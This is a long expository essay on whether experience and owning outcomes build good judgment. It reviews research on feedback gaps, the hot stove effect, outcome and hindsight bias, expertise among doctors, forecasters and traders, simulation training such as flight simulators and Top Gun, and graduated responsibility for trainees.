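Occasionally an organization is forced to find out how the people it rejected would have done. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) describes one such case. In 1979, a new law made the University of Texas Medical School at Houston admit 50 more applicants, whom it had first rejected largely because of impressions from interviews. Researchers reported in 1987 that these students had done about as well as those the school had originally chosen. The interviewers had probably seen many of their chosen students become good doctors, and without the law they would have had no reason to doubt their judgment.

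Owning the decision doesn't show the manager any of the missing results, however long she stays, and an observer at her side can't see them either. Ownership may make the problem slightly worse, because the manager, unlike the observer, has a reason to take credit for the 14 successes. A researcher who compares several companies has a better chance of finding the missing results, because one company may have hired the people another turned away.

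### The hot stove effect

People can also miss out on feedback when they give up after a bad experience. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's observation that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one, or on a cold one.

Suppose an option yields +3 or −1 with equal chances, so it is worth (3 − 1) / 2 = +1 on average. Not choosing it yields 0. A sensible-looking rule is to keep choosing the option until its average result so far falls below zero, then stop.

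- Half of the people who follow this rule lose on their first try. Their average is −1, so they stop, and they never find out that the option is a good one.
- The other half win 3 points first. Most of them keep going, and their average settles near the true value of +1.
- A few of the early winners have a long run of bad luck and stop later. In total, about 54% of people eventually give up.

These people's average estimate of the option's value would be slightly below zero, even though every result they saw was accurate. The error arises because people who underrate an option stop choosing it and so don't see the results that would correct them, while people who overrate it keep choosing it and discover their mistake.

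In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the argument to people who choose an option less often after poor results but don't abandon it. A manager whose first career changer fails may still hire one every few years, but she will correct her low opinion of them much more slowly than she would correct a high one. Denrell and March argue that ordinary learning can make people seem averse to risk or change even when they are not.

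This problem is worse for people who control their own decisions, because they choose when to stop gathering evidence. Having a stake probably adds to it, since losses give people a stronger reason to quit. After the first manager stops hiring career changers, a colleague will keep seeing results only if they can observe other managers who still hire them.

People can reduce the effect by deciding in advance how many times to try something. If everyone in the example tried the option three times before judging it, only those who lost all three times would be behind, or one person in eight instead of one in two. A company could similarly ask its managers to hire at least three people from an unfamiliar background before deciding whether to continue. It would lose some money if the idea was bad, but it would be less likely to reject a good one because of a single failure.

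### Judging decisions after the fact

Even when results are complete and on time, people can draw the wrong conclusions from them about a decision. In Baron and Hershey's original experiments on outcome bias, students rated a surgeon's decision more highly when the patient lived. A good outcome also made people think the decision-maker was more competent and made them more willing to let that person decide for them. When the decisions were about gambles, people gave a choice more credit if the rejected option turned out badly. A manager could therefore look wise because the candidate she turned down failed at another company.

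Outcome bias can reward bad methods. Suppose careful interviews lead to a good hire 60% of the time and casual ones 50% of the time, and a company compares one hire by a manager who interviews carefully with one by a manager who interviews casually. The careful manager will have the better result 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5), and the casual manager 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5). They will tie the other half of the time. A company that promotes whoever had the better result will often promote the manager with the worse method.

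Participants in these experiments judged other people's decisions, so the results don't show whether owners are more biased. But owners have an extra motive to be biased. An owner who blames her failures on circumstances, as the Massachusetts surgeons may have done, will misjudge her decisions in a way a disinterested colleague would not.

Hindsight bias affects what people think they could have known. In Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, people read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four possible endings had been. Before they answered, Fischhoff told some of them that one of the four endings was the true one, and told the others nothing about the result. People who were told that the British had won thought a British victory had been much more likely than people who weren't told the result did. They also considered different facts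 in the story relevant. The effect remained when Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending.

Hindsight bias makes it hard to learn from surprises, because people no longer feel surprised. A manager who gave a new hire an 80% chance of success may, after the hire fails, remember having had doubts all along. Her error then looks smaller than it was, and she will adjust too little.

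People can show hindsight bias even about their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various possible outcomes. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher chances to events they thought had happened. So a decision-maker who relies on memory is open to the same bias as an observer. Either could avoid much of it by writing down a probability and the reasons for it beforehand.

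People can also find meaning in information that has none. Dana and colleagues had some interviewees choose their answers at random, and the interviewers still formed confident impressions of them. Participants who only watched a random interview made nearly as much sense of it as those who conducted one. Many participants said they would rather have a random interview than none.

Telling people whether they were right may not be enough to correct this kind of confidence. The psychologists Sieck and Arkes asked people to predict, from five facts about each prospective juror, whether that person favored physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did. They performed worse than the equation and were far too confident. In two experiments, neither learning the right answers nor receiving feedback on their calibration reduced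 their overconfidence. In a third, an enhanced form of the calibration feedback reduced it, and participants then relied more on the equation and made better judgments.

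## Do people who have decided for years judge better?

If owning outcomes builds judgment, people who have made the same kind of decision for twenty years should judge better than people who have made it for two. In some professions they do, but in others they are no better or slightly worse.

### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the usual example of professionals who judge well. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 90%, it rained about 90% of the time, according to Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*. Most people are much too sure of themselves. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed experiments that asked people for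 a range they were 98% sure contained an unknown number. Between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside these ranges, when only 2% should have.

Lichtenstein and colleagues could not tell from this comparison whether the forecasters were good because of experience, training, special instructions or the things they were forecasting. A Dutch experiment in the early 1980s gives better evidence, because Allan Murphy and Harald Daan followed the same forecasters for two years. After the first year, the forecasters learned how well their probabilities had matched the weather, and their forecasts improved in the second. But they had also gained a year's practice, so the feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

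Practice may improve one part of forecasting more easily than another. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, use a standard way of splitting the Brier score:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty measures how hard the task is. If it rains on 30 days in 100, it equals 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates wet days from dry ones, and miscalibration is the penalty for stating the wrong probabilities. Here are three made-up forecasters facing the same 100 days:

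| Forecasts | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 70% on 20 days and 20% on 80 days, both correct | 0.04 | 0 | 0.17 |
| The same days, but stated as 90% and 10% | 0.04 | 0.016 | 0.186 |

The third forecaster could match the second just by checking her record and making her forecasts less extreme. To do better, she would need to know more about which days will be wet. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found a similar difference in American rain forecasts, which were relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in resolution.

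Weather forecasters also have little at stake in their predictions. They make one every day and find out the next day whether it was right, but their mistakes mostly hurt farmers and event organizers.

### Physicians

Medicine provides much more evidence about years of experience, and some of it is discouraging. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) collected 62 evaluations of whether doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or time in practice. A later review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021), covered 63 evaluations from the next sixteen years and found a very different pattern.

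| More experience went with | Studies up to June 2004 | Studies from June 2004 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Worse results on some or all measures | 73% | 22% |
| No difference | 21% | 35% |
| Better results on some or all measures | 3% | 43% |
| Results that improved, then worsened | 3% | Not reported |

These percentages give a small survey the same weight as a study of thousands of patients, so they are a rough guide. They also depend on what the studies measured. Younger or more recently trained doctors did better on all twelve knowledge tests in the earlier review. In one, doctors under 40 were more likely to know which heart attack treatments saved lives, and less likely to believe in giving lidocaine as a precaution, which trials had discredited. An older doctor who had used lidocaine for years would have seen most of her patients survive. She couldn't have known from this how they would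 have done without it, but she could have found out by reading the trials.

But knowing and following guidelines isn't quite the same as judgment. As American Medical News (2005) points out, the earlier review includes the caveat that judgment might improve with age even as measured performance declines. In the later review, the advantage of experience was clearest in patient safety, especially in surgery.

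Patient deaths are a more direct measure of results than tests of knowledge. The strongest study of outcomes in Choudhry and colleagues' review covered 39,007 heart attack patients and 4,546 doctors. Mortality was 0.5% higher for each year since the doctor had graduated, after adjustment for how sick the patients were and for the doctor's specialty and number of patients. Over twenty years that would compound to about 10%. However, the estimate is 1.85 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

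The most recent review, *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026), again suggests that age relates to patient outcomes differently for surgeons than for other doctors. It covers 17 studies with more than 7.3 million patients. Older surgeons' patients were generally less likely to die, though many of the differences in deaths around the time of surgery were small or inconsistent. In the three studies of non-surgical care, patients of younger doctors did better. Seven of the 17 studies had a severe or critical risk of bias, and hospitals may give older surgeons different kinds of patients.

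### Years are not the same as decisions

A doctor with thirty years in practice may have treated fewer patients than one with ten. In 2017, Yusuke Tsugawa and colleagues studied older Americans treated by hospital doctors. According to MDLinx's *Are older doctors wiser?*, patient mortality rose from 10.8% for doctors under 40 to 12.1% for doctors aged 60 or over. But *Can a doctor be too old to practice medicine?* notes that the difference did not appear among doctors who treated large numbers of patients. Frequent practice may maintain doctors' skills, but good doctors may also attract or accept more patients.

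*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* lists several changes that come with age and that researchers can rarely separate: declining memory, a longer gap since training, outdated knowledge, more patients seen, and a narrower specialty. Older doctors could therefore be learning a good deal from experience while something else makes their results worse.

The first years of experience may matter most. *Impact of Hospitalists Years of Experience on Clinical Outcomes of Inpatients* compared hospital doctors with one to four years of experience. Patients of second-year doctors had 41% lower odds of being readmitted within 30 days than patients of first-year doctors, and patients of fourth-year doctors had 62% lower odds. But deaths in hospital did not fall, and were higher in the fourth-year group. Patients who die can't be readmitted, so readmissions alone may exaggerate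 the improvement.

Following the same people over time avoids comparing one generation with another. Simon Goldberg and colleagues (2016) did this for 170 psychotherapists and 6,591 patients, with almost five years of data per therapist on average and up to 18 years for some. They measured each patient's improvement with a symptom questionnaire. Therapists' results got slightly worse with experience, by about 0.012 standard deviations a year, contrary to the usual belief that therapists get better. Some therapists did improve, and fewer patients dropped out early as therapists gained experience.

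Therapists make decisions in every session and care about the results, but often can't tell whether a patient would have recovered anyway. Patients who leave seldom explain why. In a separate 2016 study, Goldberg and colleagues looked at a Canadian clinic that tracked patients' progress, showed therapists their results, and had them work on their weaknesses with a consultant. Over seven years, 153 therapists improved by about 0.034 standard deviations a year. The clinic had no comparison group, so other changes could have helped, but the contrast suggests that therapists need more than years of seeing patients to improve.

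### Political experts

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) tested 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They had about twelve years of relevant experience on average, and over nearly two decades they made more than 80,000 forecasts about questions such as whether a government would fall or a war would break out. Tetlock scored them much as weather forecasters are scored. Those with more experience were not noticeably more accurate, and specialists did little better on their own subject than well-informed people from other fields. Simple statistical rules did better than most of them.

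Tetlock's result is weak evidence against the idea that owning decisions builds judgment, because most of the experts he studied did not own any. A commentator who predicts a coup doesn't have to prevent it or govern afterwards, and can usually explain away a mistake by saying that the coup nearly happened. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that watching events for years is enough to build judgment. Tetlock did find that people who drew on several ideas and doubted their own conclusions forecast better than people who relied on one big theory.

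### Traders who improve, and traders who quit

Day traders come much closer to what Taleb has in mind. They choose what to buy, risk their own money and see the result within hours. If those conditions were enough to build judgment, day traders should learn quickly.

Suppose that half of 100 new traders beat the market by 2% a year and the other half trail it by 4%. Nobody ever gets any better, but each year 10% of the good traders and 40% of the poor ones quit. These made-up figures give:

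| Year | Good traders left | Poor traders left | Average return compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | −1.0% |
| 2 | 45 | 30 | −0.4% |
| 3 | 41 | 18 | +0.2% |
| 4 | 36 | 11 | +0.6% |
| 5 | 33 | 6 | +1.0% |

Anyone comparing five-year veterans with beginners would conclude that traders learn to beat the market, although no trader has improved. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members who remain.

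Amit Seru, Tyler Shumway and Noah Stoffman (2010) separated the two effects using nine years of individual investors' trading records from Finland. They accounted for unsuccessful investors being more likely to stop trading. Some investors did get better at trading with experience. But a substantial part of what looked like learning came from people who discovered that they were bad at it and quit. Earlier studies that ignored this had greatly overestimated how fast investors improve.

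Quitting can be good judgment. A person who stops trading after losing money has learned something about herself that she couldn't have learned for certain from a book on investing, though she could have learned the odds from one. Fernando Chague, Rodrigo De-Losso and Bruno Giovannetti studied everyone who began day trading Brazilian stock index futures between 2013 and 2015. Of those who continued for more than 300 days, 97% lost money, and only 1.1% earned more than the minimum wage.

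Many people don't quit even after repeated losses. Brad Barber and colleagues found in Taiwan that unprofitable day traders were more likely to stop than profitable ones, but traders with a history of losses still accounted for 74% of day trading. So the filter Taleb describes does work, but slowly, and the people it removes have often lost a lot of money by then.

The same filter could affect the evidence on surgeons. If surgeons with poor results retire early or stop operating, older surgeons will have lower patient mortality even if nobody improves with age. Goldberg's method is less open to this problem because it compares therapists with their own earlier results.

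### Brehmer's argument

In his 1980 paper *In One Word: Not from Experience*, the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer argued that people have trouble learning from experience even if they stay in the job and see the results. His experiments used cues that predicted an outcome only some of the time. Participants tended to look for a rule that always worked. When a rule failed, they dropped it and tried another, sometimes returning to one they had already rejected. They seldom considered that the right rule might have exceptions due to chance.

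Suppose a manager predicts whether candidates will succeed by whether they ask good questions, and this rule is right 70% of the time. If she abandons the rule after a single exception, she has a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of abandoning it within five hires. She might instead keep the rule but try to guess the exceptions, going against it 30% of the time. If her guesses are no better than chance, she will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. She would do better to follow the rule every time and be right 70% of the time.

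Brehmer argues that the manager needs the idea of a probabilistic rule before she can learn one from her results. Experience won't give her the idea, because she will take every exception as proof that she has the wrong rule. She has to be taught it or read about it. Weather forecasters do learn relationships of this kind, but the US Weather Service asks them to think in probabilities, and they learn the relevant cues from meteorology. Their success is therefore consistent with Brehmer's argument that experience alone is not enough.

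### Does deliberate practice solve the problem?

The psychologist Anders Ericsson, who studied experts, agreed that years in a job are not enough. He argued that people improve quickly at first, reach an acceptable level and then do the work automatically. To keep improving, they need deliberate practice, which means working on specific weaknesses with tasks just beyond their present ability, usually with a teacher and prompt feedback. Larrick and Feiler give the example of a doctor who spends 10,000 hours on elementary cases that never challenge her.

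Larrick and Feiler point out that survivorship bias also affects the popular claim that anyone needs 10,000 hours of practice to become an expert. Researchers counted the hours of people who had already become experts, but talented beginners are more likely to keep practising. The figure therefore describes gifted people better than average ones, and even among gifted people it varies. Some chess players became grandmasters after only 3,000 hours.

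In 2014, Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies to estimate how much of the variation in people's performance was associated with deliberate practice. The share was about a quarter in games such as chess (a correlation of 0.5), a fifth in music and sport, around 5% in education, and 1% or less in professions (a correlation of at most 0.1). It was also larger in predictable activities than in unpredictable ones.

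Ericsson objected that the meta-analysis counted many activities that did not meet his definition, including practice that no teacher had designed. In 2019, he and Kyle Harwell applied a stricter definition and estimated that deliberate practice explained 29% of the differences, or 61% after correcting for measurement error. The objection to the overall figure is fair, but it doesn't show that practice works well for professional judgment. Few professionals practise in the way Ericsson describes, so the low figure for professions may reflect how people train at work more than what better training could achieve.

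Deliberate practice also differs from owning decisions. A violinist who repeats a difficult passage alone has nothing at stake. She is trying to correct a mistake that she or her teacher has already identified, and she can try again immediately. Larrick and Feiler argue that deliberate practice works best when it builds on what other people have learned and written down, because beginners on their own may focus on the wrong cues.

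### Which professions improve?

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, reliable cues and enough feedback to learn them, explain much of this pattern. Weather forecasters have both. Day traders get quick feedback but have few reliable cues to future prices. Psychotherapists may have useful cues but often don't find out whether they read them correctly. Surgeons see some complications within days. This could help explain why experience seems to benefit them more than other doctors, though operating also takes manual skill.

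Some feedback looks complete when it isn't. A shop manager who orders 100 coats and sells 70 knows that 70 customers wanted one. If she sells all 100, she can't tell whether 101 or 200 people would have bought them. Larrick and Feiler describe experiments in which people facing this problem came to underestimate demand, even when they had training and were paid for accuracy. A manager could repeat the mistake every season while her sales figures appeared to confirm her estimates.

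Competition can also hide real expertise. Larrick and Feiler explain that American football teams are good at judging college players, and that the players they rate more highly tend to have better careers. But no team consistently chooses better than the others, because every team employs skilled scouts. A scout could therefore learn a lot over twenty years and still not help her team draft better than its rivals.

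## Can simulated decisions replace real ones?

A simulator can supply a long series of similar cases with quick feedback on each, which many jobs lack. A trainee pilot can practise an engine failure on take-off five times in one morning, although she may never have one in thirty years of carrying passengers. She has to choose what to do and sees the result, but nobody dies if she is wrong. If people learn to decide well this way, real losses can't be essential to learning.

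### Doctors, nurses and mannequins

Cook, Hatala and colleagues (2011), in *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education*, combined 609 studies of training on mannequins, virtual-reality trainers, cadavers and similar equipment. About 35,000 students and health workers took part. The studies compared simulation with no training, and two-thirds of them simply tested the same people before and after. These are the average gains, in standard deviations:

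| What the researchers measured | All studies | Randomized trials only |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.20 | 0.63 |
| Skill in a test setting | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Behavior with real patients | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Effects on patients | 0.50 | 0.37 |

(The rows for skill and behavior leave out measures of speed and of the finished product.) If scores follow a bell curve, the randomized trials imply that the average trainee showed more skill than about 84% of untrained people, and that the trainee's patients did better than those of about 64% of untrained people. Some of what people learned on the simulators therefore helped patients, but the gain for patients was much smaller than the gain in test scores. Researchers usually tested skill on the same simulator used for training, and only 32 of the 609 studies measured effects on patients.

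Most of these studies also taught manual skills. Keyhole surgery was the most common subject, with 158 studies, while only 33 covered communication and teamwork. A surgeon can learn to handle the instruments without getting any better at judging who needs the operation.

Newer reviews also contain little evidence on patient outcomes. *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education* covers 30 randomized trials. Simulation raised skill scores by 0.82 standard deviations, but only three of the trials reported results for patients. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* finds that evidence on deaths and serious complications is limited, and that most studies of patients were small, short and confined to one hospital.

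Nursing schools have tested more directly whether simulation can replace real patients, which comparing it with no training can't show. *The Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Versus Patient‐Based Clinical Education in Nursing* describes three studies that compared more simulation with less over whole courses. Two found similar results, and the third found better results with more simulation. In the best known of the three, Jennifer Hayden and her colleagues (2014) randomly assigned students at ten American nursing schools to spend up to 10%, 25% or 50% of their clinical hours in simulation. The groups passed the national licensing exam at similar rates, and their managers later rated them about equally.

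This is good evidence that simulation can replace half of a student nurse's time with patients. But student nurses work under supervision, and a supervisor will usually step in before a mistake harms anyone. So the simulations replaced real practice in which students had little ownership of the outcomes of their decisions.

### How much flying does a simulator save?

Researchers in aviation measure a simulator's value with the transfer effectiveness ratio:

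ratio = (flight hours needed without the simulator − flight hours needed with it) ÷ simulator hours

Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, randomly assigned beginners at the University of Illinois to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer alongside their lessons in a light aircraft. Students without the trainer passed their final flight test after an average of 45.42 hours in the air. Those with three hours in the trainer needed 40.26, an average saving of 1.72 flight hours per trainer hour.

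An hour of instruction cost $16 in the trainer and $22 in the plane, which gives these savings per student:

| Trainer hours | Flight hours needed | Flight hours saved | Ratio | Money saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 1.72 | $66 |
| 7 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 0.97 | $38 |
| 11 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 0.68 | −$11 |

The first three hours in the trainer accounted for most of the flying time saved. The last four saved only 0.69 hours of flying in total, and Povenmire and Roscoe estimated that the trainer stopped paying for itself between the fourth and fifth hours.

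These averages include only students who passed. Ten of the 17 students with 11 trainer hours passed, compared with 13 of the 14 with three hours, although chance could explain the difference. In a similar experiment in 1969, when the trainers were new, 11 trainer hours saved 11 hours of flying. Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that instructors had since lost enthusiasm for the trainers because they kept breaking down.

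Rantanen and Talleur, in *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased flight trainers*, reviewed 19 studies spanning 56 years and found it hard to draw clear conclusions about how best to use ground-based trainers. Regulators have still come to trust good simulators. According to *The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots* (2018), the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a program in 1975 that allowed airlines to train and test pilots with no time in the actual aircraft.

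Flying well is only part of a pilot's job, though. The Illinois instructors rated students on ten flight maneuvers, so the experiment didn't test whether students got better at judging when the weather is too bad to fly.

### Top Gun

Pilots in combat have to outguess an opponent as well as control an aircraft. Between 1965 and 1968, American pilots over North Vietnam shot down only about two enemy fighters for every aircraft they lost, a much worse ratio than in the Korean War. The Navy ordered an inquiry, which blamed poor training among other things. On 3 March 1969, the Navy opened the Navy Fighter Weapons School, better known as Top Gun, according to the U.S. Navy.

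Angevine (2020) explains in *Adapting to Disruption* that students practised against aircraft similar in size and performance to North Vietnam's MiG fighters. Experienced combat pilots taught the students, who then returned to teach their own squadrons. When the air war resumed in 1972, the Navy's main fighter squadrons shot down 24 MiGs and lost two aircraft. The Air Force, which had not changed its training in time, shot down 48 and lost 24.

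The Defense Science Board's *Training Superiority & Training Surprise* (2001) treats this as an unintentional experiment and credits Top Gun for the Navy's improvement. Earlier research had found that a novice pilot had less than a 50% chance of winning a fight in which someone was shot down, while a pilot with five victories had a 95% chance. The researcher thought that combat had simply killed the weaker pilots. The board, which advises the US Department of Defense, argues that Top Gun showed that pilots can learn much of this skill without being shot at.

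But the two services differed in other ways. Navy pilots mostly attacked targets near the coast, where radar on American ships could warn them about MiGs. Air Force pilots flew in over land from Thailand with little radar cover, and MiGs often surprised them from behind. The Air Force also sent its crews home after a year or 100 missions, while Navy crews returned for several tours. Air Force pilots' average experience in their type of aircraft fell from more than 500 hours in 1965 to 240 in 1968.

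The Navy had better missiles too. Its newest Sidewinder scored 23 kills from 50 shots, while the Air Force's newest version scored four from 31. This advantage was partly an effect of training, because Top Gun's instructors told pilots to use the Sidewinder and avoid the less reliable Sparrow.

If every fight were independent, a gap as large as the one between 24–2 and 48–24 would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. But eight of the Navy's victories came on a single day, 10 May 1972. William Sayers, a former military analyst, writes on HistoryNet that the Navy won 11 fights and lost three during the rest of the war, or 3.7 to 1. In August 1972 the Air Force opened Teaball, a center that combined radar with intercepted enemy messages to warn its pilots. From then on, the Air Force shot down 26 MiGs and lost six aircraft, or 4.3 to 1. Sayers concludes that the two services did about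 equally well once both had warning of attacks. *Making a MiG-Killer*, published by From Balloons to Drones, calls Teaball as critical to the Air Force as Top Gun was to the Navy.

Sayers's comparison also has a weakness, because several Top Gun graduates fought on 10 May and their success that day should count as some evidence for the training. Angevine still thinks training was the key difference. Air Force crews interviewed after the war ranked it first among the reasons for the Navy's success, and Navy pilots described the real MiGs as "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good". Training probably helped, but nobody can tell how much of the 12-to-1 ratio it explains.

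### Practising judgment on paper

Some exercises train only the decision, without the equipment. US Marines play tactical decision games, which need little more than a sketch map. The facilitator describes a situation but leaves out important facts. A lieutenant might hear that she must hold a bridge, that she has lost radio contact with her company, and that there is gunfire behind her. She has a few minutes to decide, then gives her orders aloud as if to her own troops. The other players ask what she assumed and why. The facilitator may then change a fact, such as telling her the enemy has already blown up the bridge, and ask whether she would still do the same thing.

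These games have no correct answers, so their value depends on how good the criticism is. Evaluations have mostly asked participants whether they found the games useful. Participants generally say they did, but this doesn't show that they make better decisions.

ShadowBox is a way to provide expert criticism without having an expert in the room. Neil Hintze, a New York fire chief, came up with the idea, and Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied fire commanders, developed it. An exercise for hiring managers could work like this:

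1. The trainee reads about a candidate who says his last project failed because a supplier went bankrupt.
2. The story stops, and she ranks several options, such as rejecting him, calling his former boss, or asking when he first heard that the supplier was in trouble. She writes down her reasons.
3. She sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options, and why. They may have put the question about the supplier first, because his answer would show whether he had missed warnings.
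4. She writes down what the experts noticed that she didn't, and the story continues to the next decision.

In a 2016 trial with American soldiers and marines, Klein and Joseph Borders found that after about half a day of this training, people's rankings were 28% closer to the experts' than a control group's were. Klein's company sells the method, so independent trials would be useful.

The trial measured agreement with experts, which is only as valuable as the experts' judgment. Experienced fire commanders are probably worth imitating, but the interviewers at the Houston medical school were not. Trainees who learned to match those interviewers would have scored well on a ShadowBox test without picking better students.

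### The case method

Business schools have used simulated decisions for about a century. At Harvard Business School, which borrowed the method from Harvard's law school, students read several pages about a real manager's problem, decide what they would do, and defend their decision in front of about 90 classmates. They work through roughly 500 cases in two years, which is more major decisions than most executives make in a career. Charles Gragg, who taught there, gave the classic defense of the method in a 1940 essay called *Because Wisdom Can't Be Told*. He argued that students have to think for themselves to acquire judgment and can't get it by listening to a teacher's conclusions.

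But the case writer has already done some of that thinking by noticing that there is a decision to make and picking out the relevant facts. A manager has to do this herself, and she also has to get her colleagues to carry out her decision. Jobs's complaint about consultants therefore applies to business students too.

Little good evidence shows that teaching with cases works better than other methods. The study of MBA students' strategy course, which relied heavily on cases, had no comparison group. In 2012, Jill Thistlethwaite and her colleagues reviewed 104 papers on teaching with cases in medicine and related fields. Students and teachers liked it, but the evidence on whether students learned more was inconclusive.

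Students seem to learn more from cases when they compare them. The psychologists Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner gave management students two short cases illustrating the same negotiating strategy. Some students compared the cases, and others considered each one separately. In a face-to-face negotiation afterwards, those who had compared them were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy. They had only read and thought about other people's decisions, yet they applied what they learned to a new problem. Business schools usually teach cases one at a time, so their students may be learning less from them than they could.

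### Play money and real money

Prediction markets offer a more direct test of whether money matters. Traders buy and sell shares that pay a fixed amount if something happens, such as a dollar if a certain team wins. A price of 70 cents is then a forecast that the team has a 70% chance of winning. In 2004, Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared a real-money market with a play-money market on about 200 American football games. The favorites won about 66% of the time in the real-money market and 67% in the play-money market. Both markets also forecast better than nearly all of the roughly 2,000 people in an online contest.

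Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that real money may give people more reason to look for information, while play money gives good forecasters more influence over the price. Players can get rich in play money only by having been right before, whereas anyone can bring a large bank balance to a real-money market.

In 2006, Earl Rosenbloom and William Notz found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets on events outside sport. Sports fans follow the news for fun, so perhaps money makes a bigger difference when finding the information is a chore. That would match the trial in Israel, in which people who owned shares started following financial news.

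Market prices combine many people's opinions, so neither study shows whether individuals learned more when they could lose money. The play-money traders also cared about the results, because they were competing with other players for standing.

### What carries over to real decisions?

People who train in simulations sometimes learn to handle the exercise without learning the skill it is meant to teach. In 2013, Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator on emergencies such as an engine failure on take-off. The pilots did well when the emergencies came as they always had in training, but responded much less consistently when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Cook and colleagues suggest a similar reason for some of the rare studies in which simulation seemed to make skills worse. In those studies, people trained on one procedure, such as removing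 a gallbladder, and were tested on another, such as removing an appendix.

Skills also fade. The Defense Science Board describes Navy pilots who took an advanced bombing course with 14 hours of flying. Their average miss shrank from about 200 feet to 60, but returned to its starting level within 45 days. Refresher training can restore such skills quickly, so short sessions close to when the skills are needed may be more useful than one long course.

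Most of the evidence that simulated decisions improve judgment itself comes from people's performance on other exercises. The debiasing game improved students' choices in a business case, and ShadowBox training improved people's rankings of options on paper. Researchers would have to follow trained and untrained managers for several years to find out whether the trained managers made better hires.

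A simulator can also teach something false, because its designers have to decide what happens after each choice. Before the Vietnam War, tests predicted that the Sparrow missile would hit 71% of the time, but the testers had fired it mostly at drones that flew high and didn't try to escape. Angevine reports that about 330 Sparrows fired in combat between 1965 and 1968 destroyed 27 aircraft, a success rate of 8%. Similarly, a company that built a hiring simulator from its own records could show trainees how the people it hired had turned out, but it would have to guess how everyone it rejected would have done.

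## How can learners be given real decisions safely?

However good a simulator is, a trainee's first real decision will affect somebody. Hospitals have dealt with this problem for longer than most employers, because they can't train doctors without patients. Their usual method is graduated responsibility, in which trainees do more of the work themselves as their supervisors oversee them less closely.

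### From watching to working alone

Many hospitals now divide training into tasks and decide separately how far to trust a trainee with each one. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* sets out the levels that hospitals in Taiwan use for staff who operate scanners and radiotherapy machines. A company could use much the same levels for a new manager who is learning to hire:

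| Level | Hospital trainee | New manager |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only observes | Sits in on interviews |
| 2 | Works with a supervisor, then alone while the supervisor stands by | Runs an interview with her boss in the room |
| 3 | Works alone, while a supervisor checks everything, then only the key points, then only when necessary | Chooses a candidate, and her boss reviews the choice before she makes an offer |
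| 4 | Works independently | Hires without approval |
| 5 | Can teach others | Trains the next new manager |

Trainees begin to own decisions at level 3. At level 2 a trainee may choose what to do, but a supervisor at her side will usually correct a mistake before she sees what it would have led to. Supervisors can also take a decision away without meaning to. In *Bridging the gap*, a doctor describes telling first-year doctors which injuries to look for before they meet the patient, to "plant a seed in their head". The new doctors would get more practice if they first said what they would look for and the supervisor then added anything they had missed.

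Judging when a trainee is ready for a task is difficult, and *Ward rounds in internal medicine* says there is no gold standard for it. Supervisors consider the trainee, the task and the setting, but their own temperament and how well they know the trainee also affect the decision. It makes sense to decide task by task, because people develop unevenly. *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* reports on American residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty, as they finished their training in children's medicine. About 98% had reached the level needed to care for newborns unsupervised, but only 77% had reached it for resuscitating a patient and 53% for treating behavioral and mental health problems.

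### Do trainees now get too little freedom?

Surgical trainees in the United States have lost much of their independence. *Comparison of Outcomes of Abdominal Wall Reconstruction* attributes this to limits on working hours, pressure to make hospitals safer, and insurers' rules. Directors of advanced training programs complain that new surgeons arrive unprepared and without a sense of ownership of their patients. But senior people in many professions complain about their younger colleagues, so these complaints are weak evidence that training has got worse.

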